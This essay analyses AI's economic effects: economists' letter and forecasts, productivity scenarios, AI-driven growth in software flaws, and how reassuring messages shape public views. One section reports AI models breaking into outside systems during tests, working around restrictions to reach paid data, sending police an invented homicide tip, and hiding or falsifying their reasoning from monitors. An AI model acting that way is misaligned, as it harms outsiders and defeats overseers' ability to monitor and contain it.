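Cunningham compared the situation to driving in fog. A driver in fog would normally slow down, but the statement calls for better understanding, which economists clearly need, rather than slower AI development. Brynjolfsson's figures, drawn from the records of 4.6 million workers, show employment of 22- to 25-year-olds falling by more than 4% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI. Smith replies that the employment rate of young graduates as a whole has barely changed. Both can be true, and which occupations count as exposed depends on the measure. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘We are driving in the fog’* that Torsten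 Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures and found that they disagreed most about jobs such as telemarketing and tax preparation.

The statement names no policies. Smith refused to sign because he thought people would associate him with whatever the organisers proposed later. He also doubts that anyone can steer AI towards complementing workers. He argues that James Watt couldn't have known whether the steam engine would create more jobs than it destroyed, and that AI has even more possible uses. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing".

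Andrew McAfee, a longtime co-author of Brynjolfsson's, writes in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* that he agreed with almost everything except the call to steer AI. He also disliked that the letter listed the risks before the benefits, because he thinks AI has enough of an image problem. In his version, leaders would build the capabilities "needed to respond quickly and effectively" to whatever AI brings. This is still preparation, since no government can build a benefits system or train AI experts in a week. McAfee objects to new controls on AI before anyone knows what its effects will be. His approach suits lost jobs, but it gives no protection against a harm that leaves nobody able to respond.

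Uncertainty alone justifies only some kinds of preparation. Better labour statistics and a safety net that covers new graduates would be useful in almost any future, and would waste little if AI's effects proved modest. Halting research on algorithms could sacrifice large benefits, so its supporters have to argue that disaster is reasonably likely, or bad enough to justify a halt even if it is unlikely. The economists' statement contains neither argument, and signing it does not imply support for Christiano's pause.

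### Why Acemoglu could sign

Acemoglu signed the statement although he still expects a TFP gain of only about 0.55% over ten years, close to the forecast in his 2024 paper. Signing is consistent with that forecast because the statement is about what may happen, not what probably will. The 2024 paper also left open the possibility of a much larger change.

He also helped to revise the text. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, he said he couldn't have signed the first version and agreed wholeheartedly with the ending. Smith suspects that the organisers added the part about steering to win him over.

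That part is about the direction of AI, which matters more to Acemoglu than the size of its effect. He describes the industry's focus on AGI as "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". A small productivity gain can make displacement worse. Suppose a machine does a cashier's job for 2% less than the cashier's wage. The cashier loses a whole income, while the shop and its customers save almost nothing to spend on other people's work. If the machine cost 90% less, the savings could pay for many new jobs. Someone who expects only small productivity gains from automation therefore has more reason to want a different kind of AI.

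Acemoglu has also become more worried about near-term disruption. In August he told Lichtenberg that AI was making real advances in coding and mathematics and he feared things would go badly unless people changed its direction soon. But he saw little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding. In June he had called it "very unrealistic" to expect agents to do much of the work while people merely supervised them, according to Daniel (2026), *Who will actually thrive in the hybrid A.I.-human work force?*

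These views conflict somewhat. If agents can't do the work, firms that replace people with them should eventually have to hire people again. Acemoglu's worry makes most sense if firms keep using bad automation for years, or if AI improves more than he expects. In the second case, his 0.55% forecast would probably be too low.

The political scientist Dave Karpf argued that the letter's force comes from combining an urgent title with the names of Nobel laureates, several of them sceptics. Acemoglu's name probably makes the letter more persuasive, but its presence does not mean that he now expects AI to transform the economy.

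## Does a small economic effect mean a small danger?

Acemoglu expects a small productivity gain and still wants people to act, but others take a small economic effect as a reason to worry less. *How much will cybersecurity costs rise?* (August 2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cited an estimate that the world's cybersecurity costs would rise by $100 billion a year, or 20%. The blogger wanted to see such numbers "as a share of gdp, and then everybody can calm down" a little. That increase is about 0.1% of world output.

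Asking for exact numbers is reasonable, and the blogger was discussing only one kind of harm. But it is easy to extend the same reasoning to AI in general. In full, it would be:

1. AI will add little to GDP.
2. A technology that adds little to GDP is neither widespread nor powerful.
3. A technology that is neither widespread nor powerful cannot do great harm.
4. Heavy preparation is therefore unnecessary.

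### Can a powerful technology add little to GDP?

The first step in the argument has the most evidence. Acemoglu, the OECD and the Penn Wharton Budget Model used different inputs and all forecast fairly modest gains. Those forecasts could be wrong if AI came close to general intelligence, but the other steps are worth testing even if the forecasts are right.

The second step relies on the fact that people pay for useful things. If AI could do most office work well, some firm would profit greatly from using it, its rivals would copy it, and output would rise. When years pass without such a rise, it is reasonable to suspect that AI does better in demonstrations than at work. This reasoning is good for abilities that firms can easily buy and use.

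A technology can be widespread and still barely affect output. A study cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this use made up only 0.5–3.5% of work hours.

A technology can also be powerful without having any customers or adding much to GDP in a given year. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. The proof added almost nothing to GDP. Nuclear weapons are a more extreme example, since they make up a tiny share of output and no country has used one in war since 1945.

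### Harms that need wide adoption, and harms that don't

Narayanan and Kapoor provide the best support for the third step. They argue that AI's risks, like its benefits, come mainly from deployment, and that deployment is slowest where mistakes would do the most damage. For example, regulators supervise medical devices, and they introduced new curbs on trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices that automated trading may have contributed to. If few institutions rely on AI, and the most vulnerable ones rely on it least, its failures can't hurt many people at once.

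That is largely right about accidents in ordinary use. But attackers don't wait for a regulator's approval, and a company can lose control of a model before selling it.

| Harm | What it requires | Does a small economic effect make it less likely? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mass job loss | Many employers replacing staff with AI | Partly, though firms may replace people for a small saving |
| Dependence on AI that then fails | Hospitals, banks or power grids relying on it | Yes |
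| Cyberattack | A capable attacker and unfixed software | Hardly |
| Biological misuse | A few people with a capable model, materials and equipment | Hardly |
| Failure inside an AI company | A capable model and weak containment | Hardly |

Adopting AI makes cyberattacks somewhat easier, because every AI product a firm installs gives attackers another target. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck identified 28 flaws in AI products that attackers had exploited. But attackers can also use AI against firms that have never adopted it.

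There is little public evidence from 2026 about biological misuse. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards against theft of its weights and against its use in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. The blogger thezvi defended the decision in *Claude 4 You*, arguing that a company that might soon need such safeguards already needs them. The decision doesn't show that Claude could have helped anyone build a weapon. But it was about what a few people might do with the model, so a low GDP forecast would have been no reason to change it.

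### Software flaws in 2026

There is much more data on cybersecurity. A shared catalogue lists the software flaws that researchers find, so that people know what to fix. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by November 13 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*), while another count found 48,150 in the whole of 2025. VulnCheck says that researchers found most of this year's flaws with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). Microsoft alone announced 1,415 flaws in October, compared with about 100 a month before June (Dontje, 2026, *There's only so much code*).

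Some of the increase comes from changes in record-keeping. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* notes that VulnCheck and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, have expanded their cataloguing and added old records. A rise in published flaws is also partly good news, because people can fix a flaw once they know about it.

Attackers exploit only a small fraction of these flaws. According to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, the number of newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 was 1.4% of the number recorded, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Cornelißen reports a share close to 1.4% in November. Flaws found with AI were no more likely to be exploited. Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, and concluded that the impact so far was "real but modest".

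But if the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays the same while the total number of flaws grows quickly, attackers are exploiting more flaws. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first six months of the year and 1,363 by mid-November. If the two counts are comparable, the monthly average rose from about 80 in the first six months to about 190 after that. Google's researchers, who count differently, found 141 flaws disclosed and exploited from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, which is about two thirds more per month, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*.

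Attackers may also be getting faster. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, although the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication hardly changed. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a fix, which reveals the flaw and lets them exploit it against anyone who hasn't installed the fix. After an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software, one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within a week.

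These figures are evidence against the prediction that AI would have caused a cyber disaster by now, but they are much weaker evidence that it won't cause one later. Garrity warns that attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after it is published. Counting flaws also treats them all as equal, even though one can do far more damage than thousands of others. The NotPetya worm of 2017, which relied partly on a stolen method of breaking into Windows, did about $10 billion of damage.

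The figures are clearer evidence that AI can have large effects on security without wide adoption. Microsoft's monthly count rose fourteenfold between the spring and October, while most firms still used AI lightly.

### Failures inside AI companies

Like OpenAI's agents, some of Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed in July that this happened in security tests before deployment and that the models included Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic later edited a transcript to make it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation, but the model still attacked.

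Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned but narrow. The models kept to the exercises, didn't hide their actions or coordinate with other agents, and sometimes tried to stop. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

That is less comforting after a report Anthropic published on October 9, which includes a case that didn't involve a cyberattack. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to make up example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 the model found a page about an unsolved murder and sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip, saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

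According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. Anthropic's report also describes Claude models exploiting flaws in outside servers and working around restrictions to reach paid data.

The police department marked the tip as spam and didn't investigate it. But the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and said that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The incident was far from a catastrophe, and clearer instructions might have prevented it, but it shows that even a small model can affect outsiders during a test without its developer noticing for weeks. Anthropic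 has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring works.

The November reports are about much stronger models. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that unreleased models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

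Mills doesn't name these people or describe a particular test, so outsiders can't tell whether a model defeated strong containment or found a gap left by carelessness. Employees who want a pause may also emphasise the worst results. Still, two dozen sources is a large number, and Anthropic's spokesperson didn't deny the problem, telling Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If the spokesperson is right, a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it, and the third step of the argument fails.

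### When danger keeps growth low

Low growth can also result from harm. Moll and Imas list AI-driven cyber incidents among the reasons growth may disappoint. Suppose AI would have raised output by 3% over ten years, but cyberattacks reduce it by 2%. Economists would measure a gain of about 1%, just as they would if AI had been harmless but not very useful.

Caution can also limit AI's economic effect. According to Mills, people at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. If the companies did this because the models were too dangerous to release, AI would probably add less to GDP, but the models would still exist.

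Even a terrible disaster may reduce GDP only briefly. By mid-2021, US output had passed its pre-pandemic level, although COVID-19 had killed about 600,000 Americans.

The growth models usually leave out catastrophes. Anthropic's scenarios, for example, vary what AI can do and how widely people adopt it. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Builds Model to Predict Economy in 2030* points out that even the most extreme scenario doesn't include everyone dying, although Hubinger had put the chance of that above 10% the day before Anthropic published the scenarios. The scenarios also leave out a collapse of the AI investment boom. Economists have good reason to leave out events that their models can't represent, but the omission doesn't mean that the chance of those events is zero.

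### How much preparation a small loss justifies

The conclusion that heavy preparation is unnecessary also assumes that preparation should be proportional to the expected harm. That is sensible, because governments that prepare for every imaginable disaster will neglect more likely ones. Market figures can help them judge the size of ordinary losses. Marginal Revolution's *Numbers, numbers, numbers* (2026) cites a forecast by the insurer Munich Re that the cyber insurance market will grow from nearly $15 billion to roughly $28 billion by 2030. The blogger infers that cyber costs in general might very roughly double, but acknowledges that attacks involving AI could be especially costly.

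Insurance is a poor guide to the worst cases, since policies have payout limits and commonly exclude war. The insurance market can also grow simply because more firms buy cover.

Even a loss that is small compared with GDP can justify a lot of preparation. The OECD's highest estimate is that one severe AI failure would cost the United States $85 billion. A safeguard that cost $1 billion a year would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of such a failure by 1.2 percentage points. A government has to weigh the safeguard's cost against the losses it prevents, and the size of the economy doesn't affect that comparison.

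### Great promise doesn't mean great danger

A large economic effect also doesn't imply a large danger. Electricity and the internet transformed economies without causing human extinction. An AI system that did all the world's bookkeeping perfectly would be very valuable, but it wouldn't give anyone a new weapon. An AI company's revenue, or a forecast of 10% economic growth, is therefore weak evidence of a coming catastrophe.

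The size of AI's economic effect is still some evidence about its danger. Wide adoption makes job losses and dependence more likely. The abilities that could produce very fast growth, such as automating research, could also help attackers and make models harder to contain. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that firms won't pay for AI they can't control, very fast growth would suggest that developers had become much better at controlling it.

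## How far should fast AI progress change an economic forecast?

Economists who forecast modest growth may still expect AI to keep improving. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people how capable AI would be by 2030 and what would happen to the US economy. On average, economists gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress, but their median forecast for GDP growth was only 2.5% a year.

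The researchers surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", who have unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted their answers to compensate. Only two of the 69 came from the group of Nobel laureates and other famous economists.

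### What economists expect from capable AI

Participants gave a probability for each of three scenarios and then forecast the economy in each.

| Progress by 2030 | Examples of what AI can do | Economists' average probability | Their median forecast of yearly growth, 2025–29 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | Write literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student; do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% | 2.0% |
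| Moderate | Do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days; wash dishes as fast as a person | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | Surpass people at most mental and physical tasks; help in any home or factory | 14.0% | 3.3% |

AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios describe what AI can do, and the researchers reminded participants that adoption might lag behind.

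The average of the three growth forecasts, weighted by probability, is about 2.5%, so the economists' overall forecast is consistent with their views on AI. The overall forecast is also higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with. The economists most often attributed their caution to slow and uneven diffusion. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same survey, they also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought social unrest or an existential catastrophe could reduce growth if AI progressed rapidly.

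Their forecasts for work are less reassuring. If progress is rapid, the median economist expects 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62% in early 2026. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. The same economists expect economic growth of only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s. The AI experts expect 5.3%, still far below the 30% that some writers have discussed.

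The survey displayed past economic data prominently, which may have pulled everyone's forecasts towards the past.

### Disagreement about the economy

Economists' growth forecasts can differ because they disagree about how fast AI will improve, or because they expect different results from the same AI. Each economist will also be unsure about both questions. Karger and colleagues estimated how much each of these contributes to the variation in economists' forecasts of growth by 2030.

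| Source of variation | Share of the total |
| --- | --- |
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth at a given level of AI progress | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about AI progress | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about AI progress | 0.3% |

Nearly all of the disagreement is therefore about the economy. But economists' own uncertainty makes up most of the total, and both kinds of disagreement together make up only about a sixth.

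The 0.3% doesn't mean that they agree about AI. A quarter of them put the chance of rapid progress at 6.7% or less, and another quarter put it at 20% or more. This hardly affects their growth forecasts because they expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. If p is the chance of rapid progress, expected growth is

p × (growth if progress is rapid) + (1 − p) × (growth otherwise).

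The economists' median forecasts imply growth of about 2.3% if progress isn't rapid. The table compares someone who shares their growth forecast for rapid progress with someone who thinks rapid progress would bring growth of 10% a year.

| Chance of rapid progress | Expected growth if rapid progress brings 3.3% | Expected growth if rapid progress brings 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14% | 2.5% | 3.4% |
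| 50% | 2.8% | 6.2% |
| 90% | 3.2% | 9.2% |

An impressive new AI result can justify a higher p, but it usually provides little evidence about which column is right. An economist could become almost certain of rapid progress and, without contradiction, raise a growth forecast by less than one point. The exception is a result that removes an obstacle economists cite. For example, a cheap robot that could do most building work would be evidence about the economy as well as about AI.

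A second survey supports this reading. Participants in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, questioned in February 2026, thought rapid progress was more likely than Karger's participants did, but made much the same economic forecasts.

Tom Cunningham of METR had argued the opposite in 2025, that the disagreement was mainly about AI. Both could be right about different people. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed the people in the industry with the most extreme expectations, and that two people who chose "rapid" may have imagined different AI systems. Their calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement over which of those two is likelier as disagreement about economics. Judging by the spread of the economists' probabilities, that accounts for only about two of the 16 points. The result is good evidence about economists but weaker evidence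 about their disagreement with AI companies.

### Is AI progress speeding up?

Much of the strongest evidence of faster progress appeared after the survey closed. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training.

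Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the number of equally likely continuations that a model is in effect choosing between now shrinks by about 14% a year instead of 2%.

That contrast arises partly because the measure had barely moved before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, although OpenAI released them nearly three years apart and the models improved a great deal between them, mostly through later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also points out that loss omits such gains. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also published his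 company's loss, which has fallen over time too.

The jump may also have an ordinary explanation. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then the results of two years of research arrived in one model around March 2026. If so, OpenAI was catching up, and the fall in loss should slow once it has used up the backlog. A second year of equally fast improvement would be much harder to explain this way. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a more basic worry, that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test sample was small.

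AI is also doing more of the work at AI companies. Anthropic reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, according to METR's *Notes*. Research may not have grown as much as code, but Thomas Kwa of METR argues that the increase implies coding agents have at least doubled what an individual researcher gets done. Researchers' own estimates range from about two to four times, but METR (2026) notes that the reports containing these estimates advise a great deal of caution.

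METR later examined Anthropic's research from the inside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. He says that extra AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of research without a shortage of computing power holding it back. This counts against the strongest bottleneck arguments he has seen from economists, although a shortage could still appear later. The evidence also comes from an industry with unusually few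 of the obstacles that slow hospitals or builders.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic got a one-off gain later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress on a broad index of capability roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it started training models to reason at length. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If both companies had the same one-off speed-up, coding agents may not be the cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and credited reasoning models, which fits this explanation fairly well. But Epoch published this analysis in April, before most of the recent fall in OpenAI's loss.

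The choice of measure also matters. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index differs from Epoch AI's because it includes more coding and agent tasks, while advanced mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's. He thinks coding is the better guide to whether AI will speed up its own development.

All this justifies putting the chance of rapid progress in mental work well above the economists' 14%. In the slow scenario for 2030, AI writes good literature reviews, but Mills reported that an Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. However, the rapid scenario also requires robots that can work almost anywhere, and none of these measures covers robots.

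### From capability to everyday use

Unreliability is one reason AI capability doesn't turn directly into output. METR found in March that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's automated tests. Newer models may well do better.

A forecast also depends on how widely AI is adopted. In late 2025, 18% of US firms used AI, and those firms employed 32% of workers, according to Census Bureau figures that Korinek and colleagues used for their economic scenarios. A firm counts as a user even if its staff use AI for very little. Korinek and colleagues therefore assume that in mid-2026 AI could affect tasks making up 14% of work, and that people used it 10% of the times they did those tasks. Together, these assumptions imply that AI was used for 1.4% of all work.

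They also assume that AI raised productivity by 35% to 57% where people used it. By their formula, AI had then added only 0.25–0.4% to TFP in total. TFP normally grows by about 1% a year, so statisticians would struggle to detect an addition that small. The unremarkable figures for output and employment are therefore what one would expect in 2026 whether AI's eventual effect is small or enormous.

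### The evidence on young workers

Effects should be easier to find among the workers most exposed to AI. According to Karger and colleagues, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed US occupations had fallen by 13% relative to other workers since generative AI spread. Older workers in the same occupations were largely unaffected. Pay in these jobs rose, which could mean firms were keeping fewer but more experienced people.

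Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it didn't come from firms that had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing young workers, the firms using it would probably hire fewer of them. This is a good reason to suspect another cause, such as weaker demand, but it isn't decisive. A firm that uses AI well might win customers from its rivals and keep hiring while they cut jobs.

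Other US studies also find little change in the economy as a whole. Martha Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable. Davis found that employment in highly exposed sectors had grown more slowly than elsewhere since late 2022, but that wages there hadn't fallen. The evidence is consistent with AI making it harder for some young people to get their first job, but it doesn't establish that AI is the main cause or support claims that mass unemployment has begun.

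### Three scenarios for 2030

The model that Korinek and colleagues published with Anthropic in September 2026 turns assumptions about AI into forecasts. It separates cognitive jobs, such as management, professional, sales and office work, from all others. In the model, AI directly affects only cognitive jobs, which make up 62% of employment.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
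| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker's effort | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results at the start of 2030** | | | |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
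| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Workers' share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The first three assumptions largely determine how much AI adds to productivity. Much as in Acemoglu's calculation, the gain in TFP is roughly

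0.6 × (share of tasks) × (how often people use AI) × (productivity gain, as a logarithm),

where 0.6 is workers' share of income. This gives 0.7% for the modest scenario and 14% for the extreme one, close to the full model's 13.4%.

The formula gives a gain of about 5% if AI has the extreme scenario's capabilities but the modest scenario's rate of use, and about 2% if it has modest capabilities and the extreme rate of use. So in this model, fast AI progress matters more than fast adoption, but without fast adoption it produces only about a third of the extreme scenario's gain.

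The last two assumptions, together with how hard it is to change occupation, mostly determine who benefits. In the extreme scenario, workers' total income is about what it would have been without AI, and nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital.

The extreme scenario's 15.4% is growth in the final year only. Averaged over 2025–29, growth is about 2.3% a year in the modest scenario, 3.6% in the substantial one and 7.6% in the extreme one. Karger's economists forecast 3.3% for the same five years if AI progressed rapidly, only slightly below the substantial scenario. The two differ about later growth, since the economists expected only 3.5% a year even in the late 2040s.

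Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 US adults about AI's abilities and use in 2030. When the researchers put the answers into the model, the median result was close to the substantial scenario, with growth of 5.3% in the final year. Yet the public in Karger's survey, asked directly about growth, gave a median forecast of about 2.4% a year. The surveys used different people and periods, and fewer than a third of the 10,980 answered every question required for the model. Still, many people probably either expect capable AI without having thought through its economic effects or expect obstacles the model leaves out.

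The model has important gaps that could make its estimates too low or too high. It leaves out rapid advances in robotics. In the model, faster research adds less than 1% to labour productivity by 2030, partly because the researchers set AI's rate of improvement themselves, so better research doesn't improve the AI. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, more than one outside reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI would accelerate technology. Other reviewers doubted that jobs exposed to AI would shrink at all, or considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment. The researchers don't assign probabilities to the scenarios, so being in the middle doesn't make "substantial" their forecast.

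### What to look for by the end of 2028

Korinek and colleagues find that the three scenarios hardly differ until after 2027. The most useful early sign is how much work people actually do with AI. The model's curves for capability and use imply the following shares of all work:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| End of 2027 | 2% | 4% | 7–8% |
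| End of 2028 | 3% | 7% | 17% |
| Start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

Surveys would have to measure how much of people's work involves AI, not just how many firms use it, because a firm could go from using AI for one task to using it for fifty without changing the count.

If the modest scenario is right, more firms will adopt AI over the next two years but will keep using it for a narrow range of tasks, mostly alongside their staff, and office employment will barely change. In the substantial scenario, employment in cognitive jobs will start to shrink slowly, and pay in those jobs will fall behind pay elsewhere. Data on whether laid-off office workers are taking longer to find jobs in new occupations would also help distinguish the two scenarios.

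If the extreme scenario is happening, it should be obvious by late 2028. By then, AI would have added about 7% to TFP, compared with about 2% in the substantial scenario and 0.5% in the modest one. Firms would be cutting office jobs while competing for electricians and builders, whose pay would rise quickly. That contrast would be better evidence of the extreme scenario than unemployment alone, since an ordinary recession would probably hurt builders too.

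AI could keep improving quickly even if its economic effects stay small. Suppose OpenAI's loss keeps falling at its 2026 rate and maintainers accept most AI-written code, but AI does only 3% of all work at the end of 2028. This would strongly support economists who expect slow diffusion, but it would be poor evidence that AI had stopped improving. If that share reached 17% and economic growth stayed near 2%, something other than slow adoption would have to be limiting growth, such as tasks AI can't do or a lack of demand for the extra output.

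## Do reassuring messages reduce preparation?

Anthropic's three economic scenarios hardly differ until after 2027, so for at least another year governments will have to prepare without knowing which is closest to the truth. Morris worries that the view of AI as a normal technology will make people complacent about how long they have to adapt.

Reassuring messages could reduce preparation if the public believes them, wants fewer safeguards as a result, and has enough influence to affect what gets done. They could also affect the people who give them, since an official who has told everyone that something is safe may find it awkward to ask for money to make it safer. Researchers have run experiments on how the public reacts to messages about AI, but the best evidence about officials and companies comes from inquiries into disasters unrelated to AI.

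### Three speeches by an invented politician

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy, carried out in October and early November 2024. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or nothing. In the optimistic statement, the politician said that AI and automation would raise productivity and create jobs, and promised to promote these technologies. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician said that the future was uncertain and promised to do both. Participants who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue.

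The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and whether participants would sign one of three Change.org petitions, which matched the three statements.

| | Read nothing | Change after optimistic statement | Change after balanced statement | Change after pessimistic statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Want politicians to intervene | 64% | −2.6 points | +4.0 points | +6.7 points |
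| Willing to sign a petition | 45% | −3.0 points | −3.5 points | No significant change |

The optimistic statement slightly reduced demand for intervention. Given the sample size, the true fall could be anything from almost nothing to about five points. About 61% of the people who read the statement still wanted politicians to act. The fall came entirely from people who had been pessimistic beforehand.

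The gap between the optimistic and pessimistic statements is larger, at about nine points. Reassurance may therefore do more harm when it replaces a warning than when it reaches people who would otherwise have heard nothing.

The balanced statement raised demand for intervention even though it said that nobody knew what would happen. This is somewhat reassuring for officials who fear that admitting uncertainty will make the public lose interest. But the statement also made people less willing to sign a petition, mostly the optimistic one. They may have felt that a politician who promised both kinds of policy was already dealing with the issue, though the experiment can't establish this. The petition result also reflects only what people said they would do. Only about 3% of the sample actually signed, and the researchers couldn't match signatures to statements.

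People can also want politicians to intervene without wanting them to prepare for AI's risks. After people read the optimistic statement, support for innovation tax credits, which could speed up AI, rose by 3.3 points. Support for redistribution also rose slightly, whichever statement people had read.

The optimistic politician said that AI's effects would be large and good, not modest, which is closer to what Morris calls hype than to normalcy. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they no longer found a difference between the groups in demand for intervention. A US election in between may have made people forget the short text. In ordinary life, though, people hear similar messages from many speakers for years, and a single reading can't show the effect of that.

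### Beliefs move more easily than policy preferences

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested messages about one issue, energy, on 2,142 Americans. Some participants read about how AI can save energy and others about how much energy it uses, in texts attributed to either a scientist or a journalist. Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100, and the table shows the changes compared with people who read neither text.

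| | After positive text | After negative text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

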